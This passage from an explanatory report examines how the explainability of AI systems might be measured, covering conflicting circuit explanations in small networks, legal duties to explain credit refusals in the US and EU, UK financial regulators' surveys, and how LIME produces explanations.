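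So the dispute with Krishnan is substantive, and whether she is right probably varies between systems. It depends on how completely the available tests cover the ways a system could go wrong. If she is right about a particular system, we could still measure its explainability, but there would be less reason to.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even researchers who agree on the network, the behaviour and the test can reach different explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computes XOR, a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network has two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output.

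A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. A full explanation of the network would specify which method it uses and which neurons carry out each step. Researchers have two main strategies for finding this out, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

In one strategy, the researchers started with the network and looked for circuits, which are parts that can do the job alone. They removed everything outside each candidate circuit, ran what was left, and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activity. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

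The other strategy starts with an algorithm and searches the network for neurons that might be carrying it out. To test a match, the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms by hand and found 159 placements in the network that passed the test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

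When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The true totals for the first strategy are higher, because the researchers had to skip the largest circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

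These results show how much the share of systems that count as explained can depend on whether a system may have more than one passing explanation, which people seldom specify. If one or more is enough, every network in which Méloux and colleagues found any explanation counts as explained. If there must be exactly one, fewer than 2% of their networks qualify under the algorithm-first strategy, and none under the circuit-first strategy.

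In their counts, Méloux and colleagues use a broad definition of conflict, treating two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm but place it in different neurons. Their finding that two different algorithms both fit perfectly does not depend on this definition. A bigger limitation is that these are toy networks. The largest one they examined distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contain 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least that many. Language models could conceivably be different, though Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that somebody would have to show why.

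Some philosophers see nothing wrong with having many explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the assumption that each network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. The paper proposes judging a decomposition of a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. This is a good answer to people who disagree about the right level of detail, but a weaker one to Méloux and colleagues, who held the purpose and the type of explanation fixed and still got conflicting results.

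Whether the conflict matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict the XOR network's output can use any of the explanations. A safety researcher who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour has more reason to worry, because removing one circuit may leave another that produces the same behaviour.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using an analysis that was standard at the time, they found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. This was a statistical error, because the analysis tested a great many small volumes of the scan without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000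 tests with no real activity to detect will produce about 50 false alarms.

The equivalent in AI is to apply an explanation method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper does this with BERT, a language model, after randomising all its weights. A simple classifier could still predict to some extent whether a film review was positive, using the network's activity on 300 sentences from such reviews. This was possible because a random network scrambles its input but keeps some of the information in it. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find apparently meaningful features in random networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features.

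An explanation that looks sensible is weak evidence until someone compares it with what the same method finds in a random network. The comparison can take little computation, since 20 random versions of the network are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level. Many claims about explained neurons and features would be more convincing with this comparison.

The paper's larger proposal is that every claim to have explained a network should specify what it covers. For the bank's lending model, a specification might look like this:

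- What is explained: how the decision would change if an applicant's income or debts were different.
- Inputs: applications that the bank received in 2026.
- Class of explanations: scorecards with at most ten rows.
- Error measure: the percentage of cases in which the scorecard and the model give different decisions.

The error of an explanation e is then an average over the questions q that it is supposed to answer:

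error(e) = average over q of D(the model's true answer to q, the answer that e gives)

Here D measures how far apart two answers are. People can choose all of these ingredients to suit their purposes, but once they have chosen, which explanation has the smallest error is a matter of fact. If even the best ten-row scorecard disagrees with the model in 30% of cases, ten rows are not enough. If several scorecards tie for the smallest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

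This makes the argument about definitions much less contentious, because two researchers with different specifications are answering different questions. Researchers can still choose a specification that favours their preferred method, but readers can see that choice. Asking fewer questions doesn't help to single out one explanation, because when some explanations answer every question perfectly, dropping a question can't reduce the number of perfect explanations. The framework also isn't meant for studies of what people understand, so it suits the standards of faithfulness and full mechanism much better than the standard of usable reasons.

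### Five dimensions and no pass mark

Barez and colleagues propose a broader scheme for judging explanations of a network's internal workings. It has five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance scores given to parts of the network match what happens when researchers change those parts |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for |
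| Stability | Whether the findings survive a different random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrased input |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it, and specific to it |
| Human interpretability | Whether people who see the explanation get better at predicting the model or fixing its errors |

Barez and colleagues want researchers to report results on all five dimensions, including the unfavourable ones. This would be clearly better than choosing whichever measure a method does well on. It would also expose explanations that are plausible but not faithful, which could score well on the last dimension and badly on the first.

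However, the scheme doesn't specify when a network counts as explained. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration against experience. They also say that their metrics are not the only correct ones, and that a method's results may depend on the task. The invented company's explained share depended heavily on its pass mark for faithfulness, and the company couldn't determine that mark from the five dimensions.

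Using five tests also makes the choice of rule more important. Suppose 80% of a company's systems pass each test. If a system has to pass all five, the explained share could be anything from 0% to 80%, depending on how much the failures overlap. If the failures were independent, it would be about 33%.

### Measuring without one definition

Measurement can still be useful without an accepted definition. American statisticians publish six measures of unemployment and related problems, which differ in whether they include people who have given up looking for work or who want more hours. The figures are useful because each comes with its definition. Lipton wrote in 2016 that any claim about interpretability should likewise fix a specific definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match the evaluation to the claim, so a claim that a method helps doctors has to be tested with doctors.

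Barez and colleagues apply the same principle to safety claims. A researcher who has examined only the most important tenth of a network's connections should say that she found no deceptive circuit there, not that the network has none. Similarly, a company might say that 70% of its ten systems have feature attributions that score at least 0.75 on a named test. A reader who thinks that standard is far too low can still learn something from the figure, but she would learn almost nothing from "70% of our AI is explainable."

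Figures based on different definitions aren't comparable, even if each is labelled with its definition. If one lender counts systems that produce attributions and another counts systems that give reasons customers can use, nobody can tell which has the higher explained share. A regulator could fix that by imposing a single standard for a particular purpose, without claiming that it captures what explanation is.

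Experiments would help resolve several of the remaining disagreements, such as whether short models help doctors and whether conflicting explanations are as common in language models as in networks with six hidden neurons. Pass marks are harder to agree on, because they depend on how bad it would be to rely on a wrong explanation, and a bank and its rejected applicants may never agree about that.

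## What explanations do laws and standards require?

A bank and its rejected applicants don't have to agree on what counts as an explanation, because lawmakers have already imposed several definitions on them. To compare these, suppose that one of the invented company's boosted-tree models refuses our applicant a loan. This one has 300 trees, and the company could send her any of four letters:

- Letter A: "Your score was below our minimum."
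- Letter B: "The main reasons were your debts relative to your income and the length of your credit history."
- Letter C: "If your debts had been a third lower, we would have approved the loan."
- Letter D: a printout of all 300 trees, with her path through each one marked.

### Reasons for a refusal in American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in American lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it denies her credit, it must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender may not simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

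The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, states in its official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender has to name the real factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with her creditworthiness, as with the age of her car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that hers was too short.

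Regulation B therefore demands a limited kind of faithfulness and doesn't insist on reasons that the applicant can act on. It also leaves lenders some choice about which reasons to give. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for a credit scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. These methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, as in this invented scorecard:

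| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Gap, first method | Gap, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 22 | 15 | 12 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 28 | 24 | 13 | 9 |
| Debts relative to income | 12 | 20 | 30 | 8 | 18 |
| Income | 18 | 22 | 34 | 4 | 16 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name the applicant's credit history and missed payments under the first method, and her debts and income under the second. The two lists don't overlap, but the scorecard used all four factors. A regulator counting accurate notices would presumably accept either list.

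A boosted-tree model is harder to fit into this scheme because it doesn't award separate points for each factor. A single path through a tree may combine income, debts and credit history. The company would need a post hoc method such as SHAP to divide the score among the inputs, and the company could imitate either official method by choosing which group of applicants to compare her with. The CFPB accepts other methods that give substantially similar results, but neither of its two official methods can run directly on the tree model, so there is no official result to compare with. Letter B would probably still pass if the attributions are faithful and the company hasn't left out another principal reason.

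The CFPB issued two circulars on this problem but withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency took the position that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In the second circular, which Compliance Alliance reproduces, it told lenders that they could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons were not the real ones.

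They were among 67 documents that the agency withdrew that day. In its notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) argues that consumer lawyers can still use them in court.

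The withdrawal probably matters more for enforcement than for the definition. The official interpretation, which requires lenders to describe the actual factors accurately, is not on the list of withdrawn documents. There is no longer a current federal statement that a complicated model is no excuse, but a lender that gives inaccurate reasons would still seem to violate the interpretation as written.

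### "Meaningful information" in European law

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

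In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company turned down a customer, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit. The Vienna court trying to enforce her rights saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal. If so, the explanation was plausible but not faithful, and CK had reason to doubt it only because it contradicted the refusal.

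An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose much more. At a minimum, he wanted the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so she could check the information.

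The CJEU chose a different standard, holding that CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, so Letter D fails. The company must provide the explanation even if its model is complex.

The judges also suggested that, for a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the proposal by Wachter and colleagues about the applicant who needed an income of £45,000, and it is roughly what Letter C does. Letter B looks weaker because it names two factors without indicating how the model used them. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says the person must be able to understand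 both which of her data the company used and how it used them.

The words "actually applied" make this a faithfulness standard, but an applicant who receives Letter C can't easily check whether the letter meets it. She could pay off a third of her debts and apply again, but the model may have changed by then. Under the judgment, a company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

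That seems a reasonable compromise, but it depends on a very patient applicant. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation, and more than five years later she was still trying to have that ruling enforced.

The right also covers only decisions that are solely automated, which leaves a large gap. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an earlier ruling narrowed this gap by counting a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, our applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 15. The rules may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that legislators were still negotiating amendments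 to the GDPR.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two relevant duties, one about systems and one about decisions. Article 13, as passed in 2024, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as our lender. Providers must also supply instructions with the information deployers need.

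Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer need only have based the decision on the system's output, so the right can apply even if a loan officer made the final choice, which would close much of the gap in the GDPR.

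But our applicant can't use it yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them and Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed delay, officials told member states that Article 86 would have no practical effect during the delay because no system would yet count as high-risk. The final law postpones the same provisions, so their reasoning should still hold.

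Even after December 2027, many refusals may fall outside Article 86. The exemption for older systems, described earlier, applies to deployers as well as providers. Under the European Union's amending law, it also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline and the design stays the same. A lender that buys an unchanged 2026 credit model in 2029 would apparently not have to give its rejected applicants an explanation under Article 86. But lenders do retrain their models, and the exemption may not apply if retraining counts as a significant change to the design.

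It is not yet clear exactly what would satisfy either article. A provider that ships the tree model with an attribution tool and clear instructions could plausibly argue that it complies with Article 13, but the article doesn't specify how faithful the attributions must be. Technical standards were supposed to set such details, and their late preparation was one of the official reasons for the delay.

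### The four letters compared

| | Regulation B | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 (from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A: score too low | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Letter B: two main factors | Passes if accurate and complete | Probably fails | Incomplete without the model's role |
| Letter C: a third less debt | Passes only if debt was the sole principal reason | May pass | Incomplete without the model's role |
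| Letter D: all 300 trees | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |

The official texts clearly settle only two of these entries, Letter A under Regulation B and Letter D under the GDPR. The rest are inferences that courts could disagree with, especially those in the last column.

The company's best option is to combine Letters B and C and add a sentence or two about what the model did and what the loan officer did. That letter would have a good chance of satisfying all three rules. The refusal would then count as explained in both the United States and Europe, even though nobody can follow the model's 300 trees. If the company sent only Letter A after a refusal by one of its four scorecards, the explanation would fail, even though anyone can work through the scorecard by hand. Compliance depends on the letter, though the model's design affects how easily the company can write a good one.

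### Attempts at a common definition

Standards bodies have tried to describe explanation for AI in general, without tying it to loans or to any particular right. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021:

1. Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
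3. Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output or how it works.
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The first principle requires only that an explanation exist, while the second and third cover its quality. It is useful to separate those two because Letter D could fully satisfy the third and completely fail the second. The fourth principle, which has no equivalent in the credit and privacy rules, covers cases a system isn't equipped to judge. If our applicant has spent ten years working abroad and the model's training data included almost no one like her, the system should flag her case instead of producing a confident score with plausible reasons.

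However, the principles don't specify how many applicants have to understand a letter or how accurate it has to be. Two companies could adopt all four principles and still report shares of explained systems that can't be compared.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025. According to ISO's scope statement, the document describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups and gives guidance on when to use each one. Its table of contents has separate headings for ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, auditors and the people affected by a system's decisions. It also lists the audience's expertise and the completeness and depth of an explanation as separate properties.

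This makes the document a promising source of shared vocabulary. A company could use its terms to state whom an explanation is for and how complete it is meant to be, which would make published figures easier to interpret. But the document helps organisations choose a method and doesn't define when a system passes, so anyone counting explained systems would still have to decide how complete an explanation must be for, say, a loan applicant.

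ISO's draft includes an annex on limitations that may be just as valuable. Its headings include over-interpretation and excessive persuasion, which are both risks for a lender that judges its letters by customer satisfaction.

### A share of decisions

Regulation B and Articles 15 and 86 all concern a particular decision about a particular person. A lender can comply with them without showing that anyone understands its model as a whole. If a regulator wanted a percentage from one of these rules, the natural one would be a share of decisions:

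share with adequate reasons = (decisions with an explanation that meets the rule) ÷ (decisions that the rule covers)

Article 13 is different because it sets requirements for the system itself. Once it applies, one could in principle measure the share of high-risk systems that comply.

The denominator of the decision share depends heavily on which decisions the rule covers. The invented company's seven lending systems make 190,000 decisions a month. Suppose they refuse 30% of applicants, or 57,000 people. Regulation B entitles all of them to reasons, but it doesn't cover the 800,000 chatbot replies, which are not credit decisions. Even if every refused applicant got an excellent letter explaining why, the company would have explained only 5.7% of its million monthly decisions.

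Under the GDPR, applicants may have to request an explanation to get one. Suppose a company rejects 57,000 applicants, all through solely automated decisions, and 2% of them request an explanation. If the company answers all 1,140 requests well, it can report that it explained 100%, although the other 55,860 applicants may not know why the model rejected them. A useful figure would have to state whether it is a share of refusals or of requests.

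A share of this kind would be easier to measure than most of the others discussed so far, because a supervisor wouldn't need a list of every AI system in the country. She could draw 400 of the company's refusal letters at random and check them against the model. If 340 were adequate, the estimated share would be 85%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The hard part is checking accuracy, which requires access to the model and an agreed test of faithfulness.

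None of the three rules requires lenders to report how many of their explanations are adequate, so an authority that wanted to publish that figure would probably have to collect and test the letters itself.

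## What do surveys of deployed systems report?

Some regulators have asked firms how well they understand their own AI, which is faster and cheaper than testing lenders' letters one by one. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019. Their figures are probably the closest thing to a direct estimate of the share of deployed AI systems that can be explained, although most are shares of firms rather than systems, and the firms assess themselves.

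### In-house and third-party systems

The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that gave full responses.

One survey finding comes close to measuring the share of AI systems that can be explained. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary of the results by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 77% of firms rely on deep technical understanding for AI systems they developed themselves, compared with only 24% for systems from outside suppliers. For supplier systems, most firms rely on the supplier's assurances and on their contracts.

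It is tempting to turn these percentages of firms into a percentage of systems. Third-party systems make up 39% of all the systems that firms reported, which leaves 61% developed in-house. If the percentages for firms also held for systems, firms would have a deep understanding of a little over half of their AI:

0.61 × 77% + 0.39 × 24% ≈ 56%

Third-party systems make up a larger share, 53%, of the systems that firms rate as highly material, which roughly means important to the business. The same calculation for this group gives 49%.

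These estimates could be far off, because a few firms own much of the AI. The top ten respondents account for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the highly material ones. For example, suppose 100 firms have 1,000 in-house systems between them. Ten large firms own 430, and the other 90 firms share the rest equally. If 77 firms understand all their systems and 23 understand none, the share of systems understood is 85% when the ten large firms are all among the 77, and 49% when they are all among the 23.

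It's unclear which case is closer to the truth. Large banks can afford more specialists, but they also have more uses of AI to track. In 2024, the median large British bank reported 39 and the median large international bank 49, compared with a median of nine across all respondents.

Another weakness is that the survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) explains. Firms that already keep a list of their AI systems, and employ someone to maintain it, presumably find a long questionnaire easier to complete. If so, the results overstate how well the industry understands its AI systems. Even if the 105 firms were a random sample, the 77% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

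### How many systems could be readable by design?

The 2026 survey also gives an upper limit on the explained share that does not depend on anyone's confidence. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, makes up 56% of the systems that firms reported. These systems run on large neural networks, which are not readable by design, so at most 44% of the reported systems can be readable by design.

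The true figure must be lower, because some of the remaining systems are also hard to read. The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that gradient boosting models, which include the invented company's boosted trees, were the most common type, at 32% of all use cases. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up another 17%. Subtracting both leaves a ceiling of 51% for 2024. If boosted models still make up the same share of non-generative systems, the 2026 ceiling falls from 44% to about 27%.

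That last figure is only a rough guide, because the 2024 survey's categories (use cases and foundation models) don't exactly match the 2026 survey's (systems and generative AI). But the gap between 17% and 56% is too large to come mainly from this mismatch, so the industry has been adding the kind of AI that is hardest to explain.

Much of this AI has nothing to do with loan applicants. Operations and IT account for about 31% of the deployments in the 2026 survey. A coding tool for a bank's programmers lowers the share of the bank's systems that are readable, but it doesn't make loan refusals harder to explain.

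Counting only the most important uses in the 2024 survey lowers foundation models' share from 17% to about 13%. Firms gave the highest importance rating to 12% of their foundation-model uses, compared with 16% of all uses. These ratings reflect what matters to the firm, such as its solvency, the sums at risk and the number of customers affected. A model that wrongly refuses a few hundred people could therefore get a low rating, even though each refusal matters a great deal to the person concerned.

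### Why the 2024 survey gave both 34% and 81%

The 2024 survey is older and smaller, with 118 firms, but it asked about understanding and about explanation tools. The two questions produced very different figures:

| What firms reported | Share | Firms included |
|---|---|---|
| Using at least one explainability method | 81% | Those using AI |
| Having "partial understanding" of their AI | 46% | Those using or planning to use AI |
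| Having "complete understanding" of their AI | 34% | Those using or planning to use AI |

The most popular methods were feature importance, which 72% of firms named, and SHAP, which 64% named. Feature importance ranks a model's inputs by their overall influence. More than half of firms used three or more methods.

The percentages cover slightly different groups of firms, so they are easier to compare as counts. About 100 of the 118 firms used AI or planned to, and about 34 of these claimed complete understanding. About 88 already used AI, and about 71 of those had an explainability method. Even if every firm that claimed complete understanding had such a method, about 37 other firms had one without making that claim. Many firms evidently don't think that a method for scoring a model's inputs gives them a complete understanding of the model.

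The 81% also includes every firm that uses any explainability method on any of its AI. A bank that runs SHAP on one credit model and nothing on its other 38 systems would count. So the figure doesn't show that most systems meet even the availability standard, the weakest of the five.

By contrast, the share of systems that firms fully understood could have been well above the reported 34%, assuming the firms answered accurately. The survey asked each firm to describe its understanding of the AI technologies in its operations, whether it had developed or bought them. The question calls for one answer covering all of a firm's systems, so a firm that fully understands 48 of its 49 systems should answer "partial", and so should a firm that fully understands only one.

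Respondents can also interpret "complete" differently. A compliance officer might choose it because the firm can give every rejected applicant a usable reason. An engineer at the same firm might choose "partial" because nobody knows what most of the neurons in its fraud detector do. Both answers would be honest, so the firm's result would depend on who filled in the form. The respondents also included around a dozen firms that only planned to use AI and may have had little to understand yet.

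In the survey, 79% of firms said "appropriate transparency and explainability" constrained their use of AI (16% called it a large constraint, 38% a medium one and 25% a small one). That is almost the same as the share of AI users with an explainability method. Firms may be keeping some systems out of use because they can't explain them. This would raise the explained share of deployed systems, because the systems kept out of use wouldn't be counted.

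The 34% from 2024 covers all of a firm's AI and the 77% from 2026 only what it developed itself, so the two figures don't show that understanding has more than doubled. Legal 500 also warns that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. The results are compatible, since the Bank of England attributed the partial understanding in 2024 largely to third-party models.

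### Relying on the supplier

In 2024, third-party systems made up 33% of all use cases and about the same share of high-materiality ones, so their share has since grown fastest among the systems that matter most to firms. According to Legal 500, 81% of firms rely on supplier assurance and contracts for third-party systems.

According to Lewis Silkin, firms increasingly negotiate contract terms such as audit rights and transparency about training data, model behaviour and limitations. But even if the bank knew the model's limitations, it wouldn't know why the model refused our applicant. It would still have to get the explanation from the supplier or work it out by changing her inputs and running the model again.

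Suppliers also change their models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a group working on the industry's dependence on a few providers describes firms with limited visibility into a model's design, changes in its performance and its update schedule. Updates often arrive at short notice. A bank could accurately describe its understanding of a supplier's model in a survey and be using a different model two months later. The 2026 survey gives some reason to worry about this, because firms reported checks before deployment much more often than monitoring and periodic review afterwards.

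A few suppliers serve much of the financial industry. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) finds that 63% of the financial firms it surveyed have internal workflows built on external foundation models, and that 76% use models from OpenAI. How well hundreds of firms say they understand their AI systems may therefore depend on what a few suppliers publish. If one supplier released a good account of how its model works, the share of systems that can be explained could rise across the industry without any action by the firms using them.

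It is also unclear who should be able to explain such a system. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators place the main responsibility for AI on the regulated financial firm, compared with 18% of industry respondents and 16% of AI suppliers. The most common answer among firms and suppliers is that it depends on the case. If a bank and its supplier each expect the other to be responsible, the bank has less reason to learn how the model works and the supplier has less reason to explain it.

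Some firms doubt that they should try to understand their models' inner workings. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three discussions with banks and insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants thought the traditional emphasis on how a model maps inputs to outputs was no longer tenable, or fully effective, for increasingly complex models. Several wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

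This is a reasonable response to an opaque model, and it resembles Krishnan's argument that people should look for other ways to deal with such systems. But it could make future surveys harder to interpret. If firms come to regard a well-tested system as one they understand, the reported share will rise even if nobody has learned more about the models.

### What regulators say about opacity

The Cambridge survey ran between October 2025 and January 2026 (Fintech News Switzerland, 2026). It covers 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions: 352 financial firms, 146 AI suppliers, and 130 central banks and other financial regulators. Among the regulators, 56% named model opacity and lack of explainability as a leading risk. More of them named data privacy (80%), unreliable outputs (70%) and resilience to operational and cyber failures (59%).

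The 56% is the share of institutions that named opacity as a concern, and it can't be converted into a share of explainable systems. A regulator might name opacity because it has examined many opaque models or because it has read about them. In the survey, 48% of regulators were not using AI themselves or were only exploring it, so some probably had little direct experience with it. Each institution also counts once, so a small island's regulator has as much weight as a large economy's.

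The Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research surveyed and interviewed financial firms in the city between January and July 2026. In a passage on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* (2026) reports that more than half of the firms considered explainability and operational risk to be main challenges. Yet 90% of firms surveyed had adopted generative AI or planned to, according to Zhou's *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (2026).

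Regulators could learn more by examining models directly. In the Cambridge report, the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, discusses its Project Noor as part of a contribution on AI explainability. The report's own figures on explainability, like the British ones, come from asking people.

### Confidence and tested understanding

Self-reports can be wrong even when everybody answers honestly. In October 2026, the FCA published observations from its work with firms, some of which had assumed that their AI's outputs were clear without testing whether different groups of consumers understood them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Another firm had used AI to rewrite its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, it tested it on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. All of these firms could have told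 a survey that their communications were easy to understand, though only the firm that ran the test had evidence for it.

The FCA's expectations are closer to the usable-reasons standard than to a full explanation of the mechanism. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA accepts firms may not always be able to explain complex AI in technical detail. The regulator wants consumers to know when a firm is using AI, what role the AI plays, what its limitations are, and what they can do if something goes wrong. A bank could meet these expectations and still answer "partial understanding" in a survey.

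Using an explanation tool doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. The consultancy Jaywing describes a 2025 warning from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Many firms justify their models' decisions with SHAP and LIME, but these methods often assume that a model's inputs vary independently, which is seldom true of financial data. For example, people with low incomes tend to have high debts relative to their income. Jaywing argues that a tool may then overstate the importance of a low income and understate that of the debts that drove the decision. If that happened to our applicant, the bank would give her the wrong main reason but still count among the 81% of firms with an explainability method.

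A survey could test understanding directly. Suppose a bank says that it has a deep technical understanding of its credit model. The regulator could pick 50 past applications, change a few details in each, and ask the bank's validators to predict the model's decisions before running it. Imagine that the model approves 35 of the 50 and that the validators predict 41 decisions correctly. Somebody who knew nothing except that the model approves most people could guess "approve" every time and get 35 right. On the measure that Mayne and colleagues used for language models' explanations, the validators' knowledge is worth

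(0.82 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 40%

of the possible improvement. This would reveal much more than the word "deep", and the regulator could repeat the test on systems chosen at random from each firm's own list to estimate a share of systems. The sample would have to be compulsory, though, because the firms with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer for an exam.

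## If every output can be given an explanation, is every system explainable?

Every system is explainable only if false explanations count. LIME and SHAP, which many firms in the British surveys already use, will run on almost any model. Researchers have spent years testing whether such methods describe what the model did, and the methods have done poorly on many of the tests. Language models can also explain their answers in words, but those explanations often leave out something that changed the answer.

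### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. The user only has to be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Suppose one of the invented company's boosted-tree models refuses our applicant. A data scientist could use LIME to explain the refusal roughly as follows:

1. Create several thousand altered versions of her application, each with some of her details changed.
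2. Run the model on every version and record the scores.
3. Give each version a weight, with the highest weights for versions most like her real application.
4. Choose a few inputs, perhaps five, and fit a simple formula that multiplies each one by a number and adds up the results.
5. Report those five numbers as the explanation.

In step 4, the software looks for the formula with the smallest error:

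error = sum over altered versions of weight × (model's score − formula's score)²

Explaining a single output is quick for many models. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered versions of the input. Explaining a prediction from an image network took about ten minutes.

The formula is a straight-line approximation to the model's behaviour around one applicant. If that behaviour changes sharply there, no straight line will fit well, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of this kind may not exist. The software will still produce five numbers. It can also report how well the formula fits, but a company that counts explanations without checking the fit will include those that fit poorly.

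The building blocks of an explanation can also be unable to express the reason for an output. With photographs, LIME switches patches of the image on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No patch is responsible for that label, so a list of important patches can't explain it.

### A SHAP score of zero

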